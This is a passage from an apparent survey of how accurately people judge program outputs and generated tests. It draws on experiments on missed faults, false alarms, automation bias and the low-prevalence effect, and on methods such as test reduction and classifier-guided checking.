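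The functions in HumanEval are short and self-contained, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues expect people to do worse on more complex code. They also expect the results to hold for newer models, because they were studying the readers. Newer models write fewer incorrect assertions, but the remaining ones could be easier or harder to spot, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

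The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the person is judging. If someone accepts a generated test that treats a fault as correct behavior, the fault stays in the program. But the incorrect assertions in this experiment, like Daikon's incorrect invariants, fail when the program is correct. Someone who accepts an incorrect assertion will get false alarms later, and someone who rejects a correct one loses a check that might have caught a real fault.

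### Failures that testers produce and overlook

In all these experiments, someone gives the judge an item and asks for a verdict. A tester looking for faults has to choose an input, run the program and notice, perhaps unprompted, that the result is wrong. In early experiments by Glenford Myers (1978) and by Victor Basili and Richard Selby (1987), testers produced failures that they did not notice. A low number of reported faults can therefore mean that testers chose inputs that did not expose the faults, or that they overlooked wrong results.

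In *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, Baral and Offutt separated these two causes for automated tests. They asked people to write tests for programs with known faults, then ran each test twice, first with the person's own assertion and then with a complete oracle that checked everything the program printed. A test was "blind" if it passed the first run and failed the second, meaning its input had exposed the fault but its assertion had missed it.

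They did this with two programs. One was a scheduler that shows students when they can retake a quiz, with five faults that arose naturally while it was being written. The other was a simpler program that prints a calendar for a given month, and four of its five faults were planted. They also report an earlier study with a mixed group of testers. The counts below cover all the failures in each study.

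| Who wrote the tests | Program | Failures produced | Failures overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, software engineers and testers | Earlier study | 93 | 28 (30%) |
| Undergraduates | Quiz scheduler | 27 | 19 (70%) |
| Undergraduates | Calendar | 163 | 47 (29%) |
| Professionals | Quiz scheduler | 14 | 13 (93%) |

Baral and Offutt's own figures are 39% for the calendar and 95% for the professionals. For these two figures, they averaged the separate rates for the five faults, so a fault that caused six failures counted as much as one that caused 63.

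The calendar figure would be higher without one fault. The program didn't check its input and crashed when someone entered an invalid month. All 63 tests that triggered this failure revealed it, because a crash makes a test fail regardless of its assertion. For the other four faults, the authors' assertions missed 47 of 100 failures.

One of those faults gave August 30 days. Some people who tested August wrote an expected calendar that ended on the 30th, apparently by copying the program's output. Their tests therefore passed, although they surely knew that August has 31 days.

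The professionals' poor result comes from only 14 tests, written by five individuals or small teams. Each test ran against five faulty versions of the program, so a single weak assertion could account for several of the 13 overlooked failures. But professionals also did worse than students in the earlier study, where full-time testers overlooked 9 of 17 failures and undergraduates overlooked 4 of 30. Baral and Offutt suggest that current students learn test automation more thoroughly than older professionals did, though they call this speculation.

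These rates also include mistakes that have little to do with judging an output. Both programs print their results to the screen, and some people didn't know how to capture printed text in a test. One person wrote no assertions. The experiments did not count false alarms.

Spreadsheet users, by contrast, judge values directly, without writing test code. Phalgune and colleagues (2005), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, studied what happens when a fault-finding tool relies on these judgments. The user marks a cell's value as right or wrong, and the tool uses these marks to highlight the formulas most likely to be faulty. Wrong marks of either kind, which they call oracle mistakes, can make the highlighting misleading. Suppose an invoice total is wrong because of a faulty tax formula. If the user marks the total as right, the tool is less likely to highlight the tax formula. If the user marks a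 correct subtotal as wrong, the tool highlights the correct formulas behind it, and the user starts looking for the fault there.

### Comparing the error rates

The table gives the two rates for each experiment that measured at least one of them. A missed fault here means the judge accepted an incorrect test or assertion, or a test's author overlooked a failure.

| Experiment | Judges | Material | Missed faults | False alarms |
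|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staats and colleagues | 30 students | Invariants from program runs | 26–59% | 9–32% |
| Honfi and Micskei | 54 students | Generated tests | 33% | 25% |
| Jahangirova and colleagues | 33 students, 6 professionals | Assertions from Daikon and from people | 30% (24% unsure) | 39% (16% unsure) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Assertions from language models | 51% | 26% |
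| Baral and Offutt | Students and professionals | Failures in their own tests | 29–93% | Not measured |

The rates are not exactly comparable because the first row gives ranges of averages for each class and university, the second row gives medians, and the last row gives the lowest and highest shares from the four studies of blind tests.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 generated tests record a fault, and a team relies on people to check them. If people miss 33% of the faulty tests and wrongly reject 25% of the correct ones, they approve 33 faulty tests and 675 of the 900 correct ones. About 4.7% of the approved tests are then faulty, compared with 10% before checking. At the rates for model-written assertions, 7.1% of the approved items would be faulty, so checking would reduce the share of faulty items by less than a third.

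Rejections are even less reliable, as in the earlier cost example. If judges accept 33% of faulty tests and reject 25% of correct ones, they reject 67 faulty tests and 225 correct ones, so more than three quarters of the rejections are false alarms.

Four features of the experiments could make these rates differ from those in ordinary work. The most obvious is that many of the judges were students. Jahangirova and colleagues found that professionals did significantly better than students, but their study included only six professionals. Experience made no measurable difference to how well people judged model-written assertions, and among people who wrote blind tests, the professionals did worse. On this evidence, replacing students with professionals would not reliably lower the rates.

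The choice of faults probably matters more. Researchers who plant a fault know the right verdict, but they can also decide how hard the fault is to see. People overlooked a much larger share of failures in the quiz scheduler, which had natural faults, than in the calendar, where most faults were planted, although the scheduler was also more complicated. A natural fault that survives until testing has already escaped the programmer, so it may be subtler than a typical planted one.

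The selection of items can also push error rates up. Several of the experiments left out trivial items, which real tools produce in large numbers. When Staats and colleagues had students judge nearly everything that Daikon produced for a class, every student got some of the invariants right, sometimes more than half of them. Wrong items were also common in these experiments, making up 17% to 35% of the invariants and about half of the model-written assertions. A judge in ordinary work may see far fewer wrong items, in which case a larger share of rejections would be false alarms even if the judge were just as accurate.

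Most participants were judging code they had never seen. This probably raised the error rates, since participants in Jahangirova and colleagues' experiment named understanding the source code as their main difficulty. But familiarity with a program doesn't always prevent mistakes. The undergraduates who tested the quiz scheduler had used it in their own course, and they still overlooked 19 of 27 failures when testing it. Programmers would know their own code much better, but they might judge its output by the same misunderstanding that caused the fault. None of these experiments tested people on code they had written.

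## Why do people miss wrong outputs and reject right ones?

A tester who catches more faults than a colleague may be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or may reject more outputs, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two explanations.

### Discrimination and the criterion

The theory assumes that each output gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some faults look normal and some correct outputs look odd. The judge says "wrong" whenever the impression passes a certain strength, the criterion. If the impressions from both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, two formulas describe the judge:

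*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

As in the cost formula, the judge rejects a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the correct ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well the judge can tell right from wrong, and is 0 for a judge who is guessing. *c* is the position of the criterion, which is positive for a judge who leans towards accepting and negative for one who leans towards rejecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses both formulas to score people who check AI-assisted work.

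A judge with the median rates from Honfi and Micskei's experiment would catch 67% of the faults and reject 25% of the correct outputs. For this judge, z(*h*) is 0.44 and z(*f*) is −0.67, which gives a *d′* of 1.11 and a *c* of 0.12. That is much better than guessing, with a slight leaning towards accepting. A judge with a *d′* of 3 and no leaning would catch 93% of the faults and reject 7% of the correct outputs.

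If *d′* stays at 1.11, the judge can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. To catch 85% of the faults, the judge would have to reject 47% of the correct outputs. A judge who rejected only 10% of the correct outputs would catch only 43% of the faults.

The programmers who judged model-written assertions for Kaufman and colleagues had a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of 0.33, so they were worse at telling right from wrong and also readier to accept. These values are approximate, because the theory describes one person and the published rates combine many people. Short tests can also make z infinite, because someone who catches four faults out of four has an *h* of 100%. Researchers therefore often add half a hit and one item, which makes the score 4.5 out of 5.

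You can't tell where a judge's criterion is from accuracy alone, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out for people who decide with AI help. When half the outputs are wrong, the judge above is right 71% of the time. A judge who catches 75% of the faults and rejects 33% of the correct outputs is equally accurate, but leans towards rejecting.

### Missing knowledge

Someone who doesn't know what a program should do has nothing to compare its output with. This lowers *d′*, the measure of how well they distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, so they can both miss faults and raise false alarms.

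In software, the evidence on why people misjudge outputs comes mostly from examining where they went wrong. Honfi and Micskei's students raised many of their false alarms where the documentation had gaps. Misleading documentation also caused mistakes in CrowdOracles, an experiment that asked crowd workers to judge assertions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how much harder such errors are to catch. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

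Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which figures count, even though these rules were at the bottom of every screen. One table contained a correct figure, but participants could recognise it as correct only if they knew that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% judged it correctly.

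There were only ten tables, so these percentages may partly reflect quirks of individual tables. But they suggest that giving a judge the rules is not enough if the judge has to work out how the rules apply. A person checking invoices might likewise notice a misspelled amount but overlook a discount the customer wasn't entitled to.

### The answer on the screen

A judge usually sees the program's answer before working out their own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In an extreme case, some testers in Baral and Offutt's study apparently copied the program's output when it wrongly gave August 30 days.

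Beck and colleagues cite research on people who label data for AI training. Those who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic and less random errors than those who labelled from scratch, which fits anchoring. Agreement between several labellers is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct when they have all seen the same suggestion.

Having to do extra work after a rejection can also shift people's criterion. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore mainly made people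 more willing to accept figures. A tester who has to investigate or write a report after every rejection has a similar reason to accept a doubtful output.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not clearly improve accuracy, and it made no clear difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

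### Automated advice

People can also rely too heavily on a machine's judgment and discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this automation bias, both of which researchers have observed in settings such as aviation. People act on incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In testing, someone might approve a wrong total because a tool marked it correct, or never look at it because all the automatic checks passed.

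Automation bias varies with the judge and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. The survey suggests that some participants had little reason to check the advice properly.

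*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, reports that earlier research disagrees on whether time pressure increases the bias. But it cites a finding that less experienced physicians changed their diagnosis more often when a system contradicted them.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made their own identification, then received advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted their answer, both groups more often rejected correct advice than followed incorrect advice. They may have anchored on their first answer. Someone who is only shown an output has no earlier answer to anchor on, so this result may not apply to checking outputs.

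In the emissions experiment, about half of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more figures, including correct ones, but were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so being ready to reject figures helped accuracy more than it would with a reliable system. Because every figure carried the AI label, we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully.

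*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft contained something false or left something out. The same limitation applies here, so automation bias may not be the reason they missed the rest.

For code, the argument comes mainly from other fields. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) expects automation bias to make reviewers check less. He also argues that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty, whereas a human programmer's mistake often comes from a lapse or misunderstanding that a reviewer who thinks differently can spot. These are a software engineer's opinions, not experimental results.

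### Rare failures

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced the effect and then largely eliminated it. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next search.

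| Share of images with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were therefore slips. People had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "nothing there", as they had many times before. They answered in less than three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. So Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, and cited a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

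Later evidence from a hospital suggests the opposite. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the hospital's screening cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

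The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. A change in criterion alone would not have changed *d′*, so the radiologists may also have discriminated better in the session. They knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them, and Evans and colleagues could not separate the effects of such differences from the effect of prevalence.

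The effect also appears in tasks that don't involve searching a crowded image. Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked at one white blood cell at a time and decided whether it was cancerous (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

In a second experiment, 290 users of a commercial labelling platform judged the same kind of images. A third of the images had known answers, which users saw after responding, and the rest needed labels. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with known answers also did, users who gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the images with known answers showed cancerous cells, users missed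 fewer but raised more false alarms. The criterion therefore depended on how often users were told that a cell was cancerous, as well as on the images they had to label.

Feedback can reverse the effect of prevalence on people's judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a dot blue. People who got no feedback became more willing, and started to call some purplish dots blue. In both groups, the ability to tell the colors apart (*d′*) hardly changed.

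People can overlook rare targets even without feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did. The reversal may be limited to vague categories. For example, a reviewer who now rarely sees a serious fault might start to reject slightly awkward error messages, but probably wouldn't start to see correct totals as wrong.

Testers also get lopsided feedback. When they reject a correct output, a developer often tells them within days, but they may never hear about a fault they accepted. If the results with dots carry over to testing, testers will learn to avoid false alarms more than missed faults.

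How often people miss a failure depends on how rare that kind of failure is, as well as on how rare failures are overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A tester who often sees wrong totals may therefore still miss a rare failure, such as the program deleting a file by mistake.

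Researchers have had little success preventing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

None of these experiments used program outputs or code, so applying the low-prevalence effect to software testing is an extrapolation. It is plausible because the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in drivers who have to notice hazards. The software experiments couldn't have revealed the effect because they typically showed people many wrong items. If it does occur in software testing, people will miss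 an even larger share of faults in ordinary work than in those experiments, because faults are rarer in ordinary work.

### Is it a mistake to become more cautious?

Part of the low-prevalence effect may be sensible. Evans and colleagues compare it with the caution of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and concludes that they probably haven't. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion. If a missed fault matters *K* times as much as a false alarm, the judge should reject an output only when the evidence is at least

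β = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *K*)

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. As before, *p* is the prevalence.

Suppose that 10% of the outputs are wrong and both mistakes matter equally. Then β is 9, and the judge with a *d′* of 1.11 should reject almost nothing, catching only 8% of the faults and wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of the correct outputs. If a missed fault matters nine times as much as a false alarm, β is 1, and the same judge should catch 71% of the faults and wrongly reject 29% of the correct outputs. The rates of 67% and 25% would be best if a missed fault mattered about eight times as much. A high rate of missed faults is therefore not in itself a sign of bad judgment, because the judge may be weighing the two mistakes differently from the people who depend on the verdict.

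### Wandering attention

People who watch for rare signals tend to notice fewer of them over time, a pattern known as vigilance decline. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in the classic vigilance experiments were brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. A test result or an X-ray stays on the screen until the judge moves on, but the judge can look at it without thinking about it and so may still miss a problem.

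Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. Half of the displays contained a T for one group, and only 10% did for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This explanation differs from Fleck and Mitroff's hasty keypresses, since people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that a display contained no T. Dewis and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not control when people's minds wandered, so the causal claim is less certain than the association.

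Experiments on checking software or AI output offer little evidence about fatigue, mainly because they are short. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each later one. They may have sped up as much from practice as from fading attention. In Jahangirova and colleagues' experiment, students did about equally well in 30-minute and 45-minute sessions. Reading 300 generated tests would take ten hours, much longer than the sessions in either experiment.

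### Misplaced confidence

The programmers who judged model-written assertions were about equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts, so their confidence was of little use in identifying which verdicts were wrong.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The pictures showed things that people submit as evidence in everyday disputes, such as receipts, dented cars and spoiled food. Each person judged ten real and ten generated images and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants answered "unsure" 5.4% of the time. In their other answers, they accepted 34.6% of the generated images as real and rejected 35.8% of the real ones. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.76, with almost no bias toward answering "real" or "generated".

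Accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7, but people were still too confident. The researchers treated level 1 as a 50% chance of being right and level 7 as certainty. On that scale, the average rating of 5.18 corresponds to an expected accuracy of about 85%, but people were right only 64.8% of the time.

Slow answers were less accurate than fast ones. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth, with a median of 123 seconds, were right 60.6% of the time. Difficult images probably took longer and caused more mistakes, and the same people might have done even worse on them with less time. A slow answer isn't a reliable sign of error in every task. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether their verdict was right or wrong.

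People in the photograph study also did not improve with practice. They were right 63.2% of the time on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five.

People were more suspicious of receipts than of pictures of damaged electronics. They rejected 51.3% of the real receipts but only 31.2% of the real electronics pictures, and they also accepted fewer of the generated receipts than of the generated electronics pictures. Those who rejected a real receipt often pointed to creases, warping or uneven text. They had looked closely but didn't know that these flaws are normal on thermal paper.

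Confidence may have been more informative here because some images were easy to recognise. People spotted 93.0% of the images from one generator and 48.5% of those from another. Readers of an incorrect assertion may have no similar sign of how hard it is to judge. The study of assertions is also the better guide for software, because judging whether a photograph is real is a different task from judging whether an output is correct.

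Spinellis suggests that programmers may be so sure of themselves because they overestimate how well they understand code, just as people tend to believe they understand how a device such as a sewing machine works until they have to explain it. Someone who writes code by hand discovers gaps in their understanding when they get stuck, but a reviewer can approve a change without noticing that they didn't understand it.

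### What a verdict is worth

How far to trust a single verdict depends on the judge and on the prevalence of wrong outputs, *p*. Before the verdict, the odds that an output is wrong are *p* / (1 − *p*). A rejection multiplies these odds by *h* / *f*, and an acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*). For the judge who catches 67% of the faults (*h*) and rejects 25% of the correct outputs (*f*), the two factors are 2.68 and 0.44.

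In the earlier example of 1,000 generated tests, 10% were faulty, so the odds that a given test was faulty were 1 to 9. A rejection raises those odds to 2.68 to 9, a probability of about 23%. The table shows how much this probability changes with the share of tests that are faulty.

| Outputs that are wrong | Rejections that are justified | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
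| 10% | 23% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 31% |

Rejections are most likely to be right when faults are common, and acceptances when faults are rare, though the latter is mainly because most of the outputs were correct to begin with.

The table assumes the judge behaves the same at every prevalence. Suppose instead that the judge becomes more reluctant to reject outputs when faults are rare and catches only half of the faults, with *d′* still at 1.11. False alarms then fall to 13% of correct outputs. At a prevalence of 10%, about 30% of rejections are justified, up from 23%, but 6.0% of accepted outputs are wrong, up from 4.7%.

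At this prevalence, half of the rejections are justified when *h* / *f* is 9. A judge who still caught 67% of the faults could then reject only about 7% of the correct outputs, which requires a *d′* of about 1.9.

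## Can people check fewer outputs and still find the failures?

When faults are rare, someone who judges every output spends most of their time on correct ones. Removing or shortening tests before anyone reads them saves some of that time. Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong can save more, but people need a random sample to estimate how often the program fails.

### Removing redundant tests

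Automatically generated tests overlap a lot. A generator often creates one test for each branch (each path the program can take at a decision in the code). The program usually has to go through other branches to reach that one, so the test covers those too. A common way to shrink the suite is to keep the test that covers the most branches, then the test that adds the most new ones, and so on until none of the remaining tests covers a new branch.

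In 2010, Mark Harman and four co-authors looked for ways to generate fewer tests, specifically so that people would have fewer outputs to check. Their three algorithms produced fewer tests for five programs without losing branch coverage. According to Barr and colleagues' survey, the algorithms targeted the most deeply nested code, because a test that reaches it covers many branches on the way. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java that Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri introduced in 2011, works on the whole suite at once. It starts with random suites and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. If two suites cover the code equally well, it ranks the shorter one higher.

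A smaller test suite can cover the same code and still miss a fault. Suppose a shop should deliver free on orders of £50 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than £50". The generated tests are orders of £20, £50 and £80. The first two take the branch that charges for delivery, so a tool that minimizes the suite by branch coverage alone will keep only one of them. If it drops the £50 order, nobody will check the only test that shows the fault.

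Experiments in the 1990s gave conflicting results on how many faults reduced test suites miss. Eric Wong and colleagues found that reduced suites detected nearly as many faults as full ones, while Gregg Rothermel and colleagues found that they could detect far fewer. The time saved is easier to predict. At two minutes per test, cutting 300 tests to 100 reduces the reading time from ten hours to three hours and 20 minutes.

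### Shortening a test

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and checking whether the failure still occurs. Suppose a generated test of an online shop has eight steps:

1. Add an umbrella for £10.
2. Open the help page.
3. Change the delivery address.
4. Apply a £5 voucher, which the shop accepts only on orders of at least £5.
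5. View the basket.
6. Sort the basket by price.
7. Empty the basket.
8. Return to the home page.

The total should now be £0, but the shop shows −£5 because emptying the basket didn't cancel the voucher. The tool first tries each half of the test. The first four steps give £5 and the last four give £0, so neither half reproduces the failure. It then tries leaving out two steps at a time. Without steps 5 and 6 the total is still −£5, so the tool drops them. Removing any of the other pairs it tries makes the failure disappear, so it tries single steps and drops 2, 3 and 8. The remaining test adds an umbrella, applies the voucher and empties the basket. Removing any of these three steps would make the failure disappear.

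A delta debugging tool has to detect the failure by itself, or a person would have to judge every shortened version of the test. Detecting a crash is easy. For a wrong total, someone usually has to reject the long test's output first, and the tool can then check for the same wrong total. In that case, delta debugging saves time on investigating the failure but not on judging the original output.

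A tool that shortens a test nobody has judged yet has to preserve something other than the failure, such as the set of branches the test covers. Alex Groce and colleagues proposed this in 2014 and called it "cause reduction". Like removing whole tests, it can discard a failure. If a test adds the same item twice, the tool may drop the second addition because it runs no new code, even if that addition makes the total wrong. Shortening a test that is known to fail carries a different risk. If the tool accepts any negative total as the same failure, the shortened test may expose a different fault that also makes totals negative, and no longer expose the original one.

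### When one user is the only possible oracle

Some programs produce thousands of outputs that only one person can judge. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an email program that learns to file messages. Only the user knows where each message belongs, and the user is probably not a software tester and has little patience for testing. Earlier research on spreadsheets suggested that such users might judge fewer than ten outputs.

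The email program is a classifier, a program that puts inputs into categories after learning from examples. It also estimates the probability that its chosen category is right, which the researchers call its confidence. Ordinary software rarely comes with such an estimate. Groce and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which messages to show the user first:

- The *confidence* method starts with the messages for which the classifier's confidence is lowest. These are often ambiguous, such as a message that could belong under either "cars" or "motorcycles".
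- The *distance* method starts with the messages that are least like the training examples. It represents each message by the words it contains and takes the average cosine distance to the examples, which is 0 for messages with the same words in the same proportions and 1 for messages with no words in common.
- The *relevance* method starts with the messages that contain the fewest of the 20 words that are most useful for telling the categories apart.

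The comparison methods were random selection and two approaches a user might think of without help: picking typical messages from each category, and picking messages with many useful words.

They tested these methods on newsgroup messages, Reuters news stories and Enron emails, using the texts' existing category labels in place of a human oracle. For each collection, they trained two common kinds of classifier on 100 to 2,000 examples and selected 5 to 25 of the remaining texts for checking.

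When the classifier was 80% accurate, about 80% of the texts that the best methods selected were failures. Someone who checked 25 of these texts would find about 20 failures, compared with five in a random sample of the same size. The advantage was larger for a classifier of news stories that got only 3.5% of the texts wrong, where 63% of the texts that the confidence method selected were failures.

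The confidence method found the most failures in five of the six combinations of collection and classifier, and the distance method found the most in the sixth. All three proposed methods beat random selection. The two intuitive methods usually did no better than random selection and were sometimes worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical messages right. A user who tests a new email filter on a few obvious messages will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy.

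The selected failures could all have had the same cause, in which case finding 20 would be little better than finding one. To check this, Groce and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one text from each group of similar ones. The share of failures fell moderately at worst. Similarity is only a stand-in for a shared cause, but they had some evidence that the two were linked. When they corrected a misclassified text and retrained the classifier, similar texts were about twice as likely as random ones to change from wrong to right.

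### Failures where the classifier was confident

The confidence method can't find what Groce and colleagues call surprise failures, in which the classifier gives a wrong answer a high probability. These failures matter because users have no warning of them and because they can reveal a larger problem, such as a topic missing from the training examples.

The researchers counted failures above confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The confidence method found almost none at the higher thresholds. The distance method found significantly more failures than random selection at every threshold in three of the six combinations, and the relevance method did so at some thresholds in two combinations. Both methods look for unusual texts, and a classifier can be confident about a text unlike any in its training data. The distance method did poorly on newsgroup messages with one of the classifiers, possibly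 because most of the failures there came from overlapping topics.

One short message in an experiment with users asked whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under "religion", but the classifier put it under "computers" with high confidence. The relevance method put the message at the top of the list because it contained none of the useful words, while the confidence method put it near the bottom.

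Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues had described that experiment earlier, in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* The experiment tested a system called WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test" for machine learning). Forty-eight people, none of them computer science students, looked for mistakes in 200 newsgroup messages. The classifier had got 85% of these right, so there were 30 mistakes to find. Everyone used four versions of the program for ten minutes each, with different messages. Three versions each used a different method to mark messages to check first, and the fourth gave no advice.

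| Method | Mistakes found, out of 30 | People who found the Mission Aviation message |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Distance | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Relevance | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |
| No advice | 6.5 | Not reported |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes with the confidence method as without advice, though they still missed 18 of the 30. The improvement was smaller than in the automated experiments, which assumed a perfect judge who looked at everything selected. Participants could ignore the advice, had limited time and sometimes misjudged a message. They also judged messages from 1994 that other people had written, so they knew less about the right answer than someone sorting their own email would.

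When a user marked a message as right or wrong, WYSIWYT/ML also gave the same mark to very similar messages in the same category. In ten minutes, users made an average of 55 marks, which covered 117 of the 200 messages. In a larger collection of 1,448 messages, the same marks would have covered 623.

Copied approvals were much more accurate than copied rejections. Of the copied "right" marks, 92% agreed with the message's original newsgroup, the same share as for the users' own approvals. Only 19% of the copied "wrong" marks did. Kulesza and colleagues consider the inaccurate rejections a small problem, because the false alarms gave users only about five extra messages to look at per session. They also say users could safely skip messages with copied approvals. But the system copied about 55 approvals per session, so roughly four were wrong, which is a noticeable number to hide from the user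 in a set with 30 mistakes.

Selection also changes how far to trust a verdict. Suppose 80% of the selected outputs are wrong, and the judge catches 67% of the wrong ones and rejects 25% of the correct ones, as in the earlier examples. Then 91% of the rejections are justified, but 64% of the outputs that the judge approves are wrong. A user who wants to find failures can accept these error rates, but an approval is weak evidence that an output is correct when the system selected it because it was probably wrong.

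### Learning which tests to ask about

A conventional program has no confidence estimate, so a tool has to learn from a person's answers which outputs are likely to be wrong. LEARN2FIX, the tool in *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, does this for a fault a user has already noticed, and asks up to 30 questions.

One of its examples is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. The programmer wrote `a == b == c` to check that all three sides are equal. In C, this first compares `a` with `b`, which gives 1 if they are equal, and then compares the result with `c`. For a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 2, the program therefore compares 1 with 2 and wrongly reports that only two sides are equal.

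Starting from this failure, LEARN2FIX repeats four steps:

1. It changes the numbers in a failing test slightly and runs the program on the result. This might give 3, 3, 3, which also fails, or 3, 2, 2, which the program gets right.
2. It predicts whether the new output is wrong, using a rule that fits all the answers so far. With only one failing test, the first rule is that every output is wrong.
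3. If it predicts a failure, it asks the person whether the output shows the fault. Otherwise it usually discards the test.
4. It uses the answer to learn a new rule.

An early rule may be badly wrong, so the tool checks further before it discards a test. It generates ten tests close to the original and learns two rules from each, one assuming the generated test passed and one assuming it failed. If at least half of these 20 rules predict a failure, the tool sends the original test to the person instead of discarding it.

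For the triangle program, an ideal rule would cover two kinds of failure. The program reports two equal sides when all three are equal and longer than 1, and it reports three equal sides for triangles such as 2, 2, 1. The rule only describes when the program fails, so the tool doesn't have to learn how to classify triangles.

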